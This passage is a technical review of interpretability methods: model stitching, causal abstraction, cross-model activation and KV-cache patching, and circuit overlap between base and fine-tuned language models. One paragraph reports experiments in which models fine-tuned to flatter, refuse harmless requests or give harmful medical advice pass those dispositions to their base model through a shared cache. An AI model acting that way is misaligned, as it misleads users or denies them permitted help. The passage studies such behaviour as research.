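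The team repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. Two rows of the table below involve stylised photographs, which have altered textures, so a network trained on them has to rely more on shape. The table reports the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the second row, which reports its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Sender | Receiver | First cut | Fourth cut | Last cut | Receiver alone |
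|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | Ordinary photographs | 4.8% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary photographs | Stylised photographs | 58.4% | 65.3% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised photographs | Ordinary photographs | 10.6% | 30.3% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| Ten kinds of photograph | Ten birds' songs | 15.4% | 46.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |

(The text on the birdsong experiment gives the opposite direction, but the baseline is the birdsong network's accuracy.) Each experiment was run once, with no tuning of the stitch. The results confirm that the problem is worst at late cuts, where networks have sorted their inputs into clusters, and that some pairs don't stitch at all. Smith and colleagues suggest that the stitch in the third row failed because the sender was a weak classifier, with 56.2% accuracy on its own stylised pictures. If so, the failure reflects how poorly the sender separated the categories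 and is weak evidence of which information it used.

The most striking results depart from the original procedure, because the stitch was trained on a task that the receiver had never learned. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this objection and explain that they had to train it this way to exclude leaks. But the first experiment with coloured digits followed the original procedure, and it also failed to separate the networks that used colour from those that used shape.

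They also question the common inference that if a stitched network is more accurate than its receiver, the sender's representation is better than the receiver's. Stitching the colour network into the shape network raised accuracy, but so did stitching the shape network into the colour network at some layers. By that inference, each representation would be better than the other. Inserting a stitch into the intact shape network also raised its accuracy.

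### Stitching late layers into early ones

A measure of similarity should at least match layers that do the same job in two copies of an architecture. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tested this with 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs and, unlike Bansal's team, also joined layers at different depths. They expected each layer to be similar to one or two layers in the other network.

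A sender's layer could be stitched into almost any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier. A state from near the end of one network worked well as input to the beginning of another, which then processed it again. Stitches from early layers into late ones generally did badly. Networks with random weights also gave low accuracy, except for a few cuts near the start or end, so the stitches weren't powerful enough to solve the task on their own.

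Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. A late layer may keep just enough information about the category for the receiver to recover it, or the stitch may give the receiver a state that it never produces on its own but that happens to yield the right label. They called the second explanation the hacking hypothesis. Both could be true, since a stitch could use the surviving category information to construct such a state. To test for hacking, the team compared the stitched states with the receiver's normal ones. The differences were usually larger than for a stitch trained to match the normal states, but not by enough to settle the question.

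Balogh and Jelasity later found much stronger evidence that a successful stitch can mislead. For each layer they studied, they trained a detector to distinguish the states that ordinary pictures produce there from unfamiliar ones. In most cases, the detector could completely separate the output of a stitch trained on labels from the receiver's own states. Sometimes it could do so even when they stitched a layer to itself and initialized the stitch to leave states unchanged. In those cases, training had moved the stitch away from a perfect match because another map scored slightly better on the task.

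### Aligning networks with algorithms

Researchers who look for a particular algorithm inside a network face a similar problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a framework that tests whether changing a network's internal state has the same effect as changing a variable in a proposed algorithm.

In one of their tests, the model reads a sentence in which two people appear and one gives something to the other, and it should name the recipient. A simple algorithm first determines whether the giver is the person mentioned first or second, then names the other one. To test for that intermediate variable, a researcher re-encodes the model's hidden state with an invertible map φ and reserves some of the new coordinates for the variable. The researcher copies those coordinates from a run on a second sentence into a run on the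 first, reverses the re-encoding and lets the model continue. If the order of the names differs between the sentences, a model that uses this algorithm should switch to the other name. The score is the proportion of trials in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

Researchers train φ to make this score high, usually allowing only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction on φ, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it, provided that four further conditions hold:

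- The possible inputs can be counted, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in each layer.
- Each layer has at least one possible state that leads to each output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's variables.

These conditions are mild. If a hidden state uniquely identifies its input, an unrestricted map φ can act as a lookup table. For any combination of swapped inputs, it can select a state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The alignment can then succeed because of φ, even if the network doesn't contain the algorithm's steps.

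The proof doesn't establish whether training would find such a map or whether the map would work on new inputs. The experiments suggest that both are often possible. On held-out sentences, a flexible non-linear map aligned the sentence algorithm almost perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were still random. The 410-million-weight model didn't begin to learn the task until about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave near-perfect scores throughout. A linear map scored near-perfectly only on the fully trained model. Because random networks can't solve the task, these results go beyond the theorem.

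On a separate task, which asks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, a small random network reached over 80%. But one algorithm for this task stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map. The team attributes this to the map's limited capacity.

Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the theorem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a restricted map may miss a real mechanism, while a flexible one may find a mechanism that isn't there. Nobody has a principled rule for choosing between them. In stitching, even a linear map can mislead. The stitch in the ten-cluster example is linear, and it succeeds because the receiver has only ten possible answers.

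### Matching the receiver's own states

Balogh and Jelasity's remedy is to train the stitch without labels. Direct matching runs the same input x through both networks and chooses S and c to minimise the average distance

‖S·A(x) + c − B(x)‖

where B(x) is the receiver's own state at the cut. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which doesn't require gradient descent. The researcher then runs the stitched network and measures its accuracy as before.

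The comparison of the two methods used ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, both trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct layer as the most similar. The correct layer is either the same layer in the same network or the corresponding layer in a separately trained copy. The ResNets have eight blocks and the transformers twelve, so guessing would be right 12.5% and 8.3% of the time, respectively.

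| Layer to identify | Network | Stitch trained on labels | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | ResNet-18 | 63.8% | 100% |
| Itself | Vision transformer | 24.2% | 100% |
| Its counterpart in another copy | ResNet-18 | 35.3% | 66.4% |
| Its counterpart in another copy | Vision transformer | 10.0% | 11.9% |

Under direct matching, a layer always comes out as most similar to itself, which is a minimum requirement for a similarity measure. Using the remaining distance instead of accuracy raises direct matching's results in the last two rows to 92.5% and 25.2%. Neighbouring layers in the transformer are apparently hard to tell apart with any of the measures tested.

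Directly matching states prevents some of the tricks that Smith and colleagues exposed. A digit classifier shown a plain red patch doesn't produce its usual state for a zero, so a stitch trained on plain colours has no digit states to match. Moving the labels has no effect, because the method doesn't use them.

But direct matching can still fail when shape and colour agree in the test pictures. Each colour cluster then corresponds to a digit cluster in the receiver, and the map from the ten-cluster example sends the average of each colour cluster to the average of the matching digit cluster. If the receiver's states vary little within each category, the remaining distance will be small. These pictures can't be used to tell that the networks use different information, because none of them contains a red seven.

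The method can also be too strict or penalize the wrong errors, because it counts an error in a direction that the receiver ignores as heavily as one that changes the answer. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a close match at the cut could still lead to a much larger difference in the final layer, particularly when the cut was early. They therefore trained the stitch to match the receiver's final features. This works better in practice, but it again allows the stitch to use any state that produces the right result.

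### Using inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address the case of the missing red seven. They look for inputs that the sender treats as the same and check whether the receiver does too. A network that uses only colour has almost the same state for a red zero and a red seven, while a digit network has to distinguish them.

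Their method constructs such inputs automatically. It starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the sender's state nearly matches its state for a real photograph, though the result can look nothing like that photograph. The team then trains the stitch on these artificial pictures, with the receiver's own response to each picture as the target, and tests the stitched network on ordinary photographs. If the receiver responds to an artificial picture as it does to the original, the stitch learns a map that works for the original. If the receiver treats the picture as noise or as another category, the stitch learns the wrong response, and performance drops on ordinary photographs.

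The main test resembles Smith and colleagues' experiments. The receiver was a normal CIFAR-10 classifier, and one sender had learned to identify categories from coloured pixels that the team added to the pictures. On photographs without those pixels, this sender did little better than guessing. With standard training, every kind of stitch, including direct matching, gave high similarity scores at the deeper layers. With the artificial pictures, similarity to the biased sender quickly fell to chance. Similarity to a second copy of the normal classifier fell much less.

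The team also used the method to find stitches that had learned a shortcut by themselves. In their tests, standard stitches learned to exploit pixel patterns that neither network had seen. Training on the artificial pictures greatly reduced this, often to almost nothing.

This is a clear improvement for detecting whether two networks rely on different features. It doesn't work with a stitch trained only on labels, because the artificial picture keeps the original's label and training never uses the receiver's own response. The artificial pictures may also make the test too strict, because two networks could use the same steps on every real photograph and still respond differently to patterns that no camera would produce. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of similarity to check their results against, and they tested only image classifiers.

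### Putting the same stitch into an intact network

A stitch has trainable weights, so it can improve performance even when there is nothing to translate. Mai and colleagues control for this with a self-stitch baseline. They insert the same kind of stitch at the same layer of one intact network, train it the same way, and compare the result with the network stitched from two models.

The size of the effect shows why the control is needed. The experiment used satellite image classification to test DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and SigLIP2, which was trained on images with text. Training only a final linear classifier on DINOv2's output gave 46.7% accuracy. Inserting a trained stitch at layer 22 of DINOv2's 24 layers, with no second model involved, gave 69.9%. A stitched network that scored 60% would therefore look successful compared with the linear classifier, even though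 it did worse than DINOv2 with a stitch alone.

The networks stitched from two models did slightly better than the controls. With the cut at layer 22, stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP2 reached 71.8% and stitching SigLIP2 into DINOv2 reached 72.2%, while SigLIP2 with its own stitch reached 68.9%. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models are compatible and that stitching combines their different strengths.

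The second conclusion counts against using these gains as evidence of a shared mechanism. If the sender delivered only what the receiver would have computed, the stitched network should do as well as the receiver's self-stitch, but no better. A gain over this control suggests that the sender supplied something different. The control also doesn't prevent the cluster trick, because a colour network and a digit network could both match their self-stitches on pictures where colour and digit agree.

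Mai and colleagues also show that a stitch can fail because it was trained poorly. When they stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2 and trained the stitch only on labels, accuracy was 25.1%. With the same networks, layer and kind of map, accuracy reached 51.7% when they first trained the stitch to match the receiver's final features. Balogh and Jelasity consider stitches trained on labels suitable evidence that two representations are not functionally similar, but that seems safe only after a serious attempt to train the stitch well.

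### What a stitch measures

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a precise account of what stitching accuracy can establish. The usable information in a state is the amount by which it lowers the prediction loss for a particular task, when only a particular family of predictors can use it. They prove that stitching measures a quantity of this kind:

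information missing from the sender = max(0, best stitched loss − receiver's loss)

The best stitched loss is the lowest loss that any allowed stitch can achieve. If the result is zero, the sender's state contains all the information about the answer that the receiver's upper layers would have obtained from the receiver's own state. The formula does not measure how either network obtained that information, or information about anything other than the answer.

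Given the formula, Smith and colleagues' results are unsurprising. When every zero is red, colour and shape contain the same information about the label, so a stitch judged by how well it predicts the label cannot distinguish them. The formula also shows three choices that the result depends on.

A stitch may succeed in one direction and fail in the other, because a layer's output can contain less information than its input. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models and found many such cases. They recommend stitching in both directions and using the lower score. This detects when the sending layer contains more information than the receiving layer needs, but it doesn't distinguish Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks, which could be stitched both ways at some layers.

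The family of maps also matters, because enlarging it can never make two states look less alike. When the team measured how well one state could be reconstructed from another, similarity rose when they allowed overall scaling as well as rotations, and rose again when they allowed all affine maps. A researcher who wants to undo only a rotation could therefore allow only rotations, though this would exclude the map needed to undo a neuron-by-neuron rescaling.

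How similar layers look also depends on the task. The same layers looked more similar when the team scored them on 20 broad groups of objects than on the 100 categories within those groups. The most fine-grained task would be to reconstruct the whole input, and two networks that pass this test will pass any easier one.

The theory was tested only on image networks without attention, but its point about tasks suggests how to use stitching with language models. A linear map on a state with 4,096 entries can send at most 4,096 linearly independent states to freely chosen targets. A multiple-choice test with four possible answers needs only a few targets, so a stitch could easily pass it by moving clusters of states to those targets. This is much harder when the task is to predict the next token in many thousands of varied passages. When researchers stitch a base model to its post-trained version,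 a result on varied text is therefore better evidence than accuracy on a narrow benchmark.

### Different steps that deliver the same state

Even a perfect comparison of states would test only the interface at the cut. The two networks from the discussion of symmetries that limit a number to the range from 0 to 1 illustrate this:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The first works from the shortfall below 1 and the second from the excess over 1. Suppose each is the lower part of a larger network, and we cut the network just after it. Both output the same number for every input, so the stitch can pass it on unchanged, and direct matching finds a distance of zero. The two outputs also separate the same inputs, so neither carries information that the other lacks. The pair passes every test in this section even though the two computations use different steps. If further training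 replaced one with the other, no stitch above that point would reveal the change.

An earlier cut can reveal the difference in mechanism, depending on how we train the stitch. Let x be zero or more, and cut each network after its first hidden layer. The first network's state is s = ReLU(1 − x), and the second's is the pair (x, ReLU(x − 1)). The second network's last step subtracts the second value in the pair from the first. A stitch trained on the final answer can send s to the pair (1 − s, 0), so the last step computes 1 − s, which is correct for every allowed x. This stitch succeeds even though the second value is always 0 and subtracting it does nothing.

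Direct matching fails at the same cut. The first network's state is 0 for both x = 2 and x = 3, but the second network's states are (2, 1) and (3, 2), and no map can send 0 to both. Direct matching can therefore distinguish these two mechanisms, but only at a cut that falls between their steps. To choose that cut in a real network, a researcher would already need some idea of what the steps are.

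## Exchanging layers and activations between a model and its fine-tuned version

Researchers can often connect the layers of a base model to those of its post-trained version without training a stitching layer between them. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and seldom changes the coordinates of the hidden states, so the upper layers of one version can usually take the other's hidden states as input unchanged.

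### Joining two versions without a trained map

A direct join takes the formula for a stitched network, U(S·A(x) + c), and fixes S as the identity matrix and c as zero, which leaves

U(A(x))

An affine stitch for a residual stream 4,096 wide has about 16.8 million trainable parameters, while a direct join has none. A direct join therefore can't rearrange clusters of states to suit the receiver, as a trained stitch can. If the receiver still works when given the sender's states, those states were already in a form it could use.

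Activation patching replaces chosen internal states in one run with states from another, which can be a run of the other version of the model on the same input. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out that a direct join after layer 8 is the same as patching the residual stream at every token after layer 8. Patching can also exchange the states of only some tokens or heads, which locates a difference more precisely.

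### When the coordinates no longer match

Feeding one version's activations directly into the other's layers works only if both versions use the same coordinates at that point. Suppose a network computes 3·ReLU(x₁) + 5·ReLU(x₂), and a copy has the same hidden neurons in swapped order. Both output 6 on the input (2, −1). But if we pass the original's hidden state, (2, 0), to the copy's upper layer, which has weights (5, 3), the output is 10.

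In a transformer, the cut usually falls between two layers, where only the residual stream crosses. Reordering neurons or changing coordinates inside a head does no harm there, because those changes cancel within their own block, but rotating the stream does. If the receiver has been rotated by a random matrix Q, its upper layers undo a rotation that the sender's state x never had. They effectively receive Qᵀx, whose cosine with x is typically about 1/64 in size. The hybrid would produce nonsense even if the two complete models agreed on every input. Multiplying the state by Q at the cut fixes this. If Q is unknown, one can estimate it by running the same texts through both versions and finding the rotation that best matches their states.

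Large drift in a model's states is harder to correct. Laubrock compared the states of base and post-trained models using linear CKA, a score that equals 1 when two sets of states have the same arrangement. At the tokens of the text the model had to judge, the score was 0.97 or higher for three models, but the median was about 0.8 for two Gemma 3 models. At the position where the model answers, the Gemma medians were between 0.20 and 0.31.

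CKA is a poor test of whether a direct join will work, though, because it ignores rotations, so a rotated checkpoint would pass. Laubrock also warns that CKA is biased upward when there are far fewer texts than dimensions, as in his experiment. A more relevant check is to train a linear probe (a simple classifier that predicts a property from the internal states) on one version and apply it to the other, because rotating one version would make the probe fail.

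The most direct way to check whether combining layers from two versions causes damage is to run the hybrid. Laubrock measured how well each hybrid predicted ordinary text, and confirmed that hybrids with almost everything from one version behaved like that version. He also tested hybrids on a task where post-training had left performance almost unchanged. If both versions do a task equally well, a hybrid should too, and a drop in performance would mean that the join itself causes damage.

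### What a successful exchange supports

A successful exchange shows that, on the inputs tested, the receiving model can use the other model's states in the same role as its own. This is causal evidence, which small weight changes and similar-looking states don't provide.

A successful exchange doesn't show that both versions produced their activations by the same steps, since the two networks that limit a number to the range from 0 to 1 could also exchange outputs perfectly. Activations taken from near the output may also already contain the finished answer, so that the receiving model only has to pass it on.

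A failed exchange is also ambiguous, because the mechanism may have changed, the two models may use different coordinates for their activations, or further training may have adjusted the two halves of the network to each other.

### Entity tracking in Llama and its descendants

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where. The model's input lists the contents of seven boxes (the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q and so on), and the model has to complete "Box F contains the".

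They first looked for the circuit in the base model, Llama-7B, and found 72 attention heads that work in four steps:

1. At the earlier mention of the box's label, some heads collect information about that part of the text.
2. At the label in the question, other heads detect the position of the right object.
3. At the last token, the "Position Transmitter" heads pass this position on.
4. The "Value Fetcher" heads use the position to attend to the object and retrieve its name.

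The team then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions. They replaced the output of each remaining head with its average and left the MLP blocks in place. Guessing would give 14% accuracy.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
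| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%. The base model's circuit therefore still works in all three fine-tuned models, and in the two arithmetic models it does better than the whole base model. But it doesn't account for all of their performance. A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads, which include nearly all of the original heads. Patching in states from prompts with a different object, label or position showed that the corresponding groups of heads had the same roles in every model, and that the added heads performed the same functions.

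Finally, the team ran the same prompts through Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model, and copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the Value Fetcher outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level, and copying the Position Transmitter outputs also raised it substantially. Prakash and colleagues found it interesting that this worked at all, since fine-tuning could have moved the information into different directions.

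The Position Transmitter patch is better evidence than the Value Fetcher patch that the two models share the step of using position to find the object. The Value Fetcher heads output the object's name, so copying their output gives the base model something close to the answer, which would help however the fine-tuned model had found the object. After the Position Transmitter patch, the base model's own Value Fetcher heads still have to use the position to find the object, and they succeed.

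### What later exchanges changed

Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally altering them. But they studied only one task in three fine-tuned models, and said others would need to test whether the result was typical. Later work exchanged states in both directions and covered more kinds of behaviour, and its results were less uniform.

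Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged the stored keys and values through which a model reads earlier tokens. If a fine-tuned model's cache makes the base model behave like the fine-tuned one, the change in behaviour comes from how the model processed the earlier tokens. If not, the new weights matter while the model writes its answer. (Keys and values use each head's own coordinates, so this exchange would fail after a change of coordinates inside the heads that a join between layers would tolerate.)

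In experiments on three models fine-tuned with LoRA on 12 tasks, conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly transferred to the base model when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. Dispositions, such as flattery or harmful advice, transferred to a substantial degree. A Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. Its base model gave none on its own, but gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer. Capabilities, such as extracting records into a structured format, mostly did not transfer.

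In the other direction, giving the fine-tuned model the base model's cache removed most of the conventions and dispositions but usually had much less effect on capabilities. At the most extensive level of exchange, 17% to 41% of answers on one capability task repeated endlessly, so the lower scores there partly reflect damage from the patch.

These results are compatible with the transfer of entity tracking, because the two teams exchanged different states. Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of heads that carry out the task, while Loos and Eberle let the receiving model compute each new token with its own weights. Where the cache was enough, the base model's weights could already produce the behaviour given suitable states. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning in such cases may work like a steering vector written into the prompt's representation. But with higher learning rates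 or full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on their own cache.

### Swapping layers in a model that judges authorship

Laubrock asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that representation into an answer. He used six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion weights (two Gemma 3 models, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5) and their post-trained versions. Each model read German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, and judged whether a human or an AI had written each text.

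He measured how strongly each model preferred the answer "AI" for each text and calculated a sensitivity score, d′. A score of 0 means the model ranks AI texts above human ones no better than chance, and a negative score means it tends to rank the human texts higher. A score of +0.43 corresponds to ranking the AI text higher in about 62% of AI–human pairs, and −0.50 to about 36%.

Linear probes could extract the needed information from the models' states, with median scores from 1.35 on the chat messages to 3.70 on the textbook summaries, although classifiers that only counted words did about as well or better. The models' own answers were often near or below chance, and post-training lowered their sensitivity by 0.34 on average. The change varied a lot, and sensitivity fell with all three prompt wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type.

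Checkpoints from each stage of post-training are available for OLMo 2 and Apertus. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from +0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed near zero. OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at the same stage and changed little after that. Laubrock therefore joined the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of each of these 32-layer models.

| Model | Lower layers | Upper layers | Sensitivity |
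|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | All 32 from base | None | +0.43 |
| Apertus | All 32 fine-tuned | None | −0.04 |
| Apertus | First 8 from base | 24 fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| Apertus | First 8 fine-tuned | 24 from base | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | All 32 from base | None | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 | All 32 fine-tuned | None | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | First 16 from base | 16 fine-tuned | −0.01 |
| OLMo 2 | First 6 fine-tuned | 26 from base | −0.48 |

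The hybrids behaved like whichever model supplied their lower layers. In Apertus, eight lower layers from the base model were enough to restore discrimination, and eight from the fine-tuned model were enough to abolish it. If fine-tuning had changed only the last stage of processing, the upper layers would have determined the behavior instead.

But the second Apertus hybrid scored −0.50, far below both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Swapping the lower fine-tuned layers into the base model lowered its score by 0.93, while swapping in the upper ones raised it by 0.16. If these effects added up, the complete fine-tuned model would score −0.34, not −0.04. One possible reason is that fine-tuning adjusted the upper layers to the new lower ones, so the base model's upper layers process their output incorrectly.

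The control task was to judge whether factual claims were true, which both versions of each model did about equally well. All the hybrids stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range, so joining the layers doesn't disrupt judgments in general. Laubrock acknowledges that this control is only partly reassuring, because the models were well above chance on it, while their authorship judgments were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. A suitable control would be another near-chance judgment that post-training had not changed, but he did not run one.

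The result also held only partly for the chat messages. In Apertus, the first 8 base layers again restored the base level, but producing the fine-tuned level took the first 16 fine-tuned layers rather than the first 8.

In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) found the largest effect in late layers instead. Zhou exchanged overlapping windows of MLP blocks between base and instruction-tuned models and measured how far the provisional prediction in the last fifth of the network was from the final one. Instruction-tuned models reach their final predictions later. Putting late instruction-tuned blocks into base models increased the distance by 0.34 nats, a unit of difference between predictions, while early and middle blocks hardly changed it. In a separate run, the real late blocks increased the distance by 0.327 and matched random changes by only 0.003, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing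 layers near the output.

The two studies measured different things, and Zhou exchanged only MLP blocks, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they show that which layers matter in an exchange depends on the effect being measured. Accordingly, Zhou doesn't claim that the late blocks form a self-contained module for following instructions.

### Patching the text or the question

Layer swaps don't show which part of the prompt carries the difference. Laubrock's standard prompt gives the text first, then the question and a cue for the answer. He exchanged the states after layer 16 either at the tokens of the text or at all the tokens after the text.

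Exchanging the text states had almost no effect. Fine-tuned Apertus scored −0.11 with the base model's text states, compared with −0.04 unpatched, and the base model stayed at +0.43 with the fine-tuned model's. Exchanging the states after the text transferred the whole difference. The fine-tuned model rose to +0.41 and the base model fell to −0.42. In OLMo 2, the same exchange raised the fine-tuned model from −0.50 to +0.04 and lowered the base model from −0.12 to −0.61.

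Patching the text states made no difference at any layer in OLMo 2, but in Apertus it accounted for 22% to 64% of the effect at layers up to 12, depending on the layer and the direction of the exchange.

These patches locate the change but don't identify the computation that made it. By layer 16, attention in every lower layer has already moved information from the text to the question tokens. Patching those tokens transfers all of that information, including any effect of changes in how the lower layers process the text. The swaps' result about early layers and the patches' result about question tokens are also not independent, because both methods replace the same residual stream, the swaps at all tokens and the patches at only some.

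Laubrock repeated the analysis on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", where fine-tuning improved the answers. The Apertus base model scored −0.88 and the OLMo 2 base model scored +0.80, although probes could tell from either model's internal states whether every statement was true. After supervised fine-tuning, Apertus scored 4.54, the maximum, and OLMo 2 scored 3.36.

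In OLMo 2, patching the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model after layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, even though the base model still computed all higher layers and the states for all other tokens. The base model's upper layers could therefore already use a good representation of negation, and fine-tuning had changed what they received. In Apertus, patching the statement's states transferred at most 23%, but patching the states for the tokens after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. Similar improvements in behaviour can thus come from changes at different steps.

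In the same sweep on the two Gemma 3 models, the post-trained states after the statement transferred nearly all of the improvement to the base models from about the middle of the network, despite the low CKA scores on the authorship texts. This suggests that an exchange can be useful even when the similarity score is low, but the results are less certain than the others because the Gemma base models seldom gave either of the permitted answers.

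### Transferring features between models of different sizes

Models of different sizes don't inherit shared coordinates from a common parent model, so exchanging layers or activations between them requires a trained map. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained affine maps from each model's states to the other's, and penalised maps that didn't undo each other.

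The hybrids didn't perform as well as the larger model. Connecting the lower half of GPT-2 small to the upper half of GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). The Gemma hybrid that ran from the small model to the large one did worse than either model alone.

Probes transferred best. A probe trained on the states of a 70-million-weight Pythia model was about as accurate on the mapped states of a 160-million-weight model as a probe trained on the larger model. Both models therefore encode the tested properties in a form that a linear map can align, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether either model uses them.

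Transferring a steering vector does test how the receiving model responds. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in a particular language. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors that make the model follow formatting instructions transferred less well.

The team also used the maps to convert whole sparse autoencoders. Without further training, the converted autoencoders described the larger model's states better than random autoencoders but clearly worse than ones trained on that model, partly because they can cover only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Starting from them still saved 30% to 50% of the computation needed to train a good autoencoder for the larger Pythia model.

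Features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently in GPT-2, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Even a successful transfer didn't always preserve a feature's role exactly. One feature in GPT-2 small helps switch off an attention head. After the transfer, it did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium but also helped activate attention there, which the team could not explain.

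## What circuit comparisons show after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Comparing circuits should work better than comparing weights, because researchers select a circuit for its effect on a behaviour. They search for the circuit in the base model and again in the post-trained model, then measure how much the two overlap. The measured overlap depends heavily on what they compare and how they select it.

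### Nodes, edges and neurons

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever one node reads what another has added to the residual stream. At the start of fine-tuning and at ten later checkpoints, they estimated how much each edge affects the answer and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit.

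Most nodes stayed in the circuit throughout, but edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Fine-tuning all the weights gave the same pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning builds a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components. The entity-tracking circuit, by contrast, kept its heads and gained more. Llama-7B could already track entities before fine-tuning, but Pythia-1.4B solved only 15.7% of the number-sequence problems before fine-tuning and up to 92.7% afterwards with LoRA. Pythia's initial circuit therefore reproduces the behaviour of a model that mostly fails at the task, so the comparison is better evidence of how an ability forms than of whether one survives.

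Edges are also bound to look less stable than nodes in a circuit of this size. A node normally counts as part of the circuit if any of its edges does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts 80,581 possible edges in Pythia-1.4B, which works out to 393 edges at each of its 408 heads and MLP blocks. A random 5% of the edges would have less than a one in 500 million chance of missing a given node entirely. Two random circuits of that size would therefore share practically all their nodes but only about 5% of their edges. Real circuits aren't random, but high node overlap is still weak evidence of stability when the circuit contains thousands of edges.

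A study of individual neurons found much less overlap. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared two sets of prompts for each task and selected the 200 MLP neurons whose average activation differed most between the two sets. The table shows how many neurons, matched by layer and number, were selected in both a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

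| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harmful requests | 17 (8.5%) | 28 (14%) |
| Capital cities | 29 (14.5%) | 58 (29%) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 39 (19.5%) | 24 (12%) |

The selected neurons were in similar layers, though. In Llama, an average of 84% of them were in the last three layers before instruction tuning and 85% afterwards. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning replaces most of the individual neurons but keeps their distribution across layers.

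The overlap is low but far above chance, since two random sets of 200 neurons from the last three layers would share fewer than two. The selection is also based only on how strongly neurons respond, so it can include neurons that don't affect the answer. Rescaling a gated neuron, one of the symmetries described earlier, can make its activation ten times larger without changing the model's output. A rescaled copy of a model could therefore have an entirely different top 200. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to rescale neurons this much, but selecting them by activation still has one of the problems of comparing weights.

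### How cut-offs and noise affect overlap

When a cut-off on importance scores decides which components belong to a circuit, small changes in the scores can greatly change the circuit's membership. Suppose six components have scores of 10, 9, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, and the circuit consists of the top four. Further training lowers the third and fourth scores by 0.2 and raises the fifth and sixth by 0.2. The new circuit contains the first, second, fifth and sixth components, so half of the old circuit has been replaced although no score changed by more than about 4%.

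The scores are also estimates based on few prompts. Herring and colleagues used only eight of each kind for the capital-city and agreement tasks. They didn't report how many neurons two selections from the same model would share, so we can't tell how much of the turnover came from instruction tuning.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides a baseline of this kind for another task. It ran the same circuit search three times on each of five Pythia models, using newly drawn examples each time. In the smallest model, 68% to 73% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, but in Pythia-1.4B only 21% to 27% did. Yet each circuit's accuracy on the examples used to find the others was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own examples. The weights were the same in every search, so a researcher who mistook one of these repeats for a post-trained model would wrongly infer a major reorganisation.

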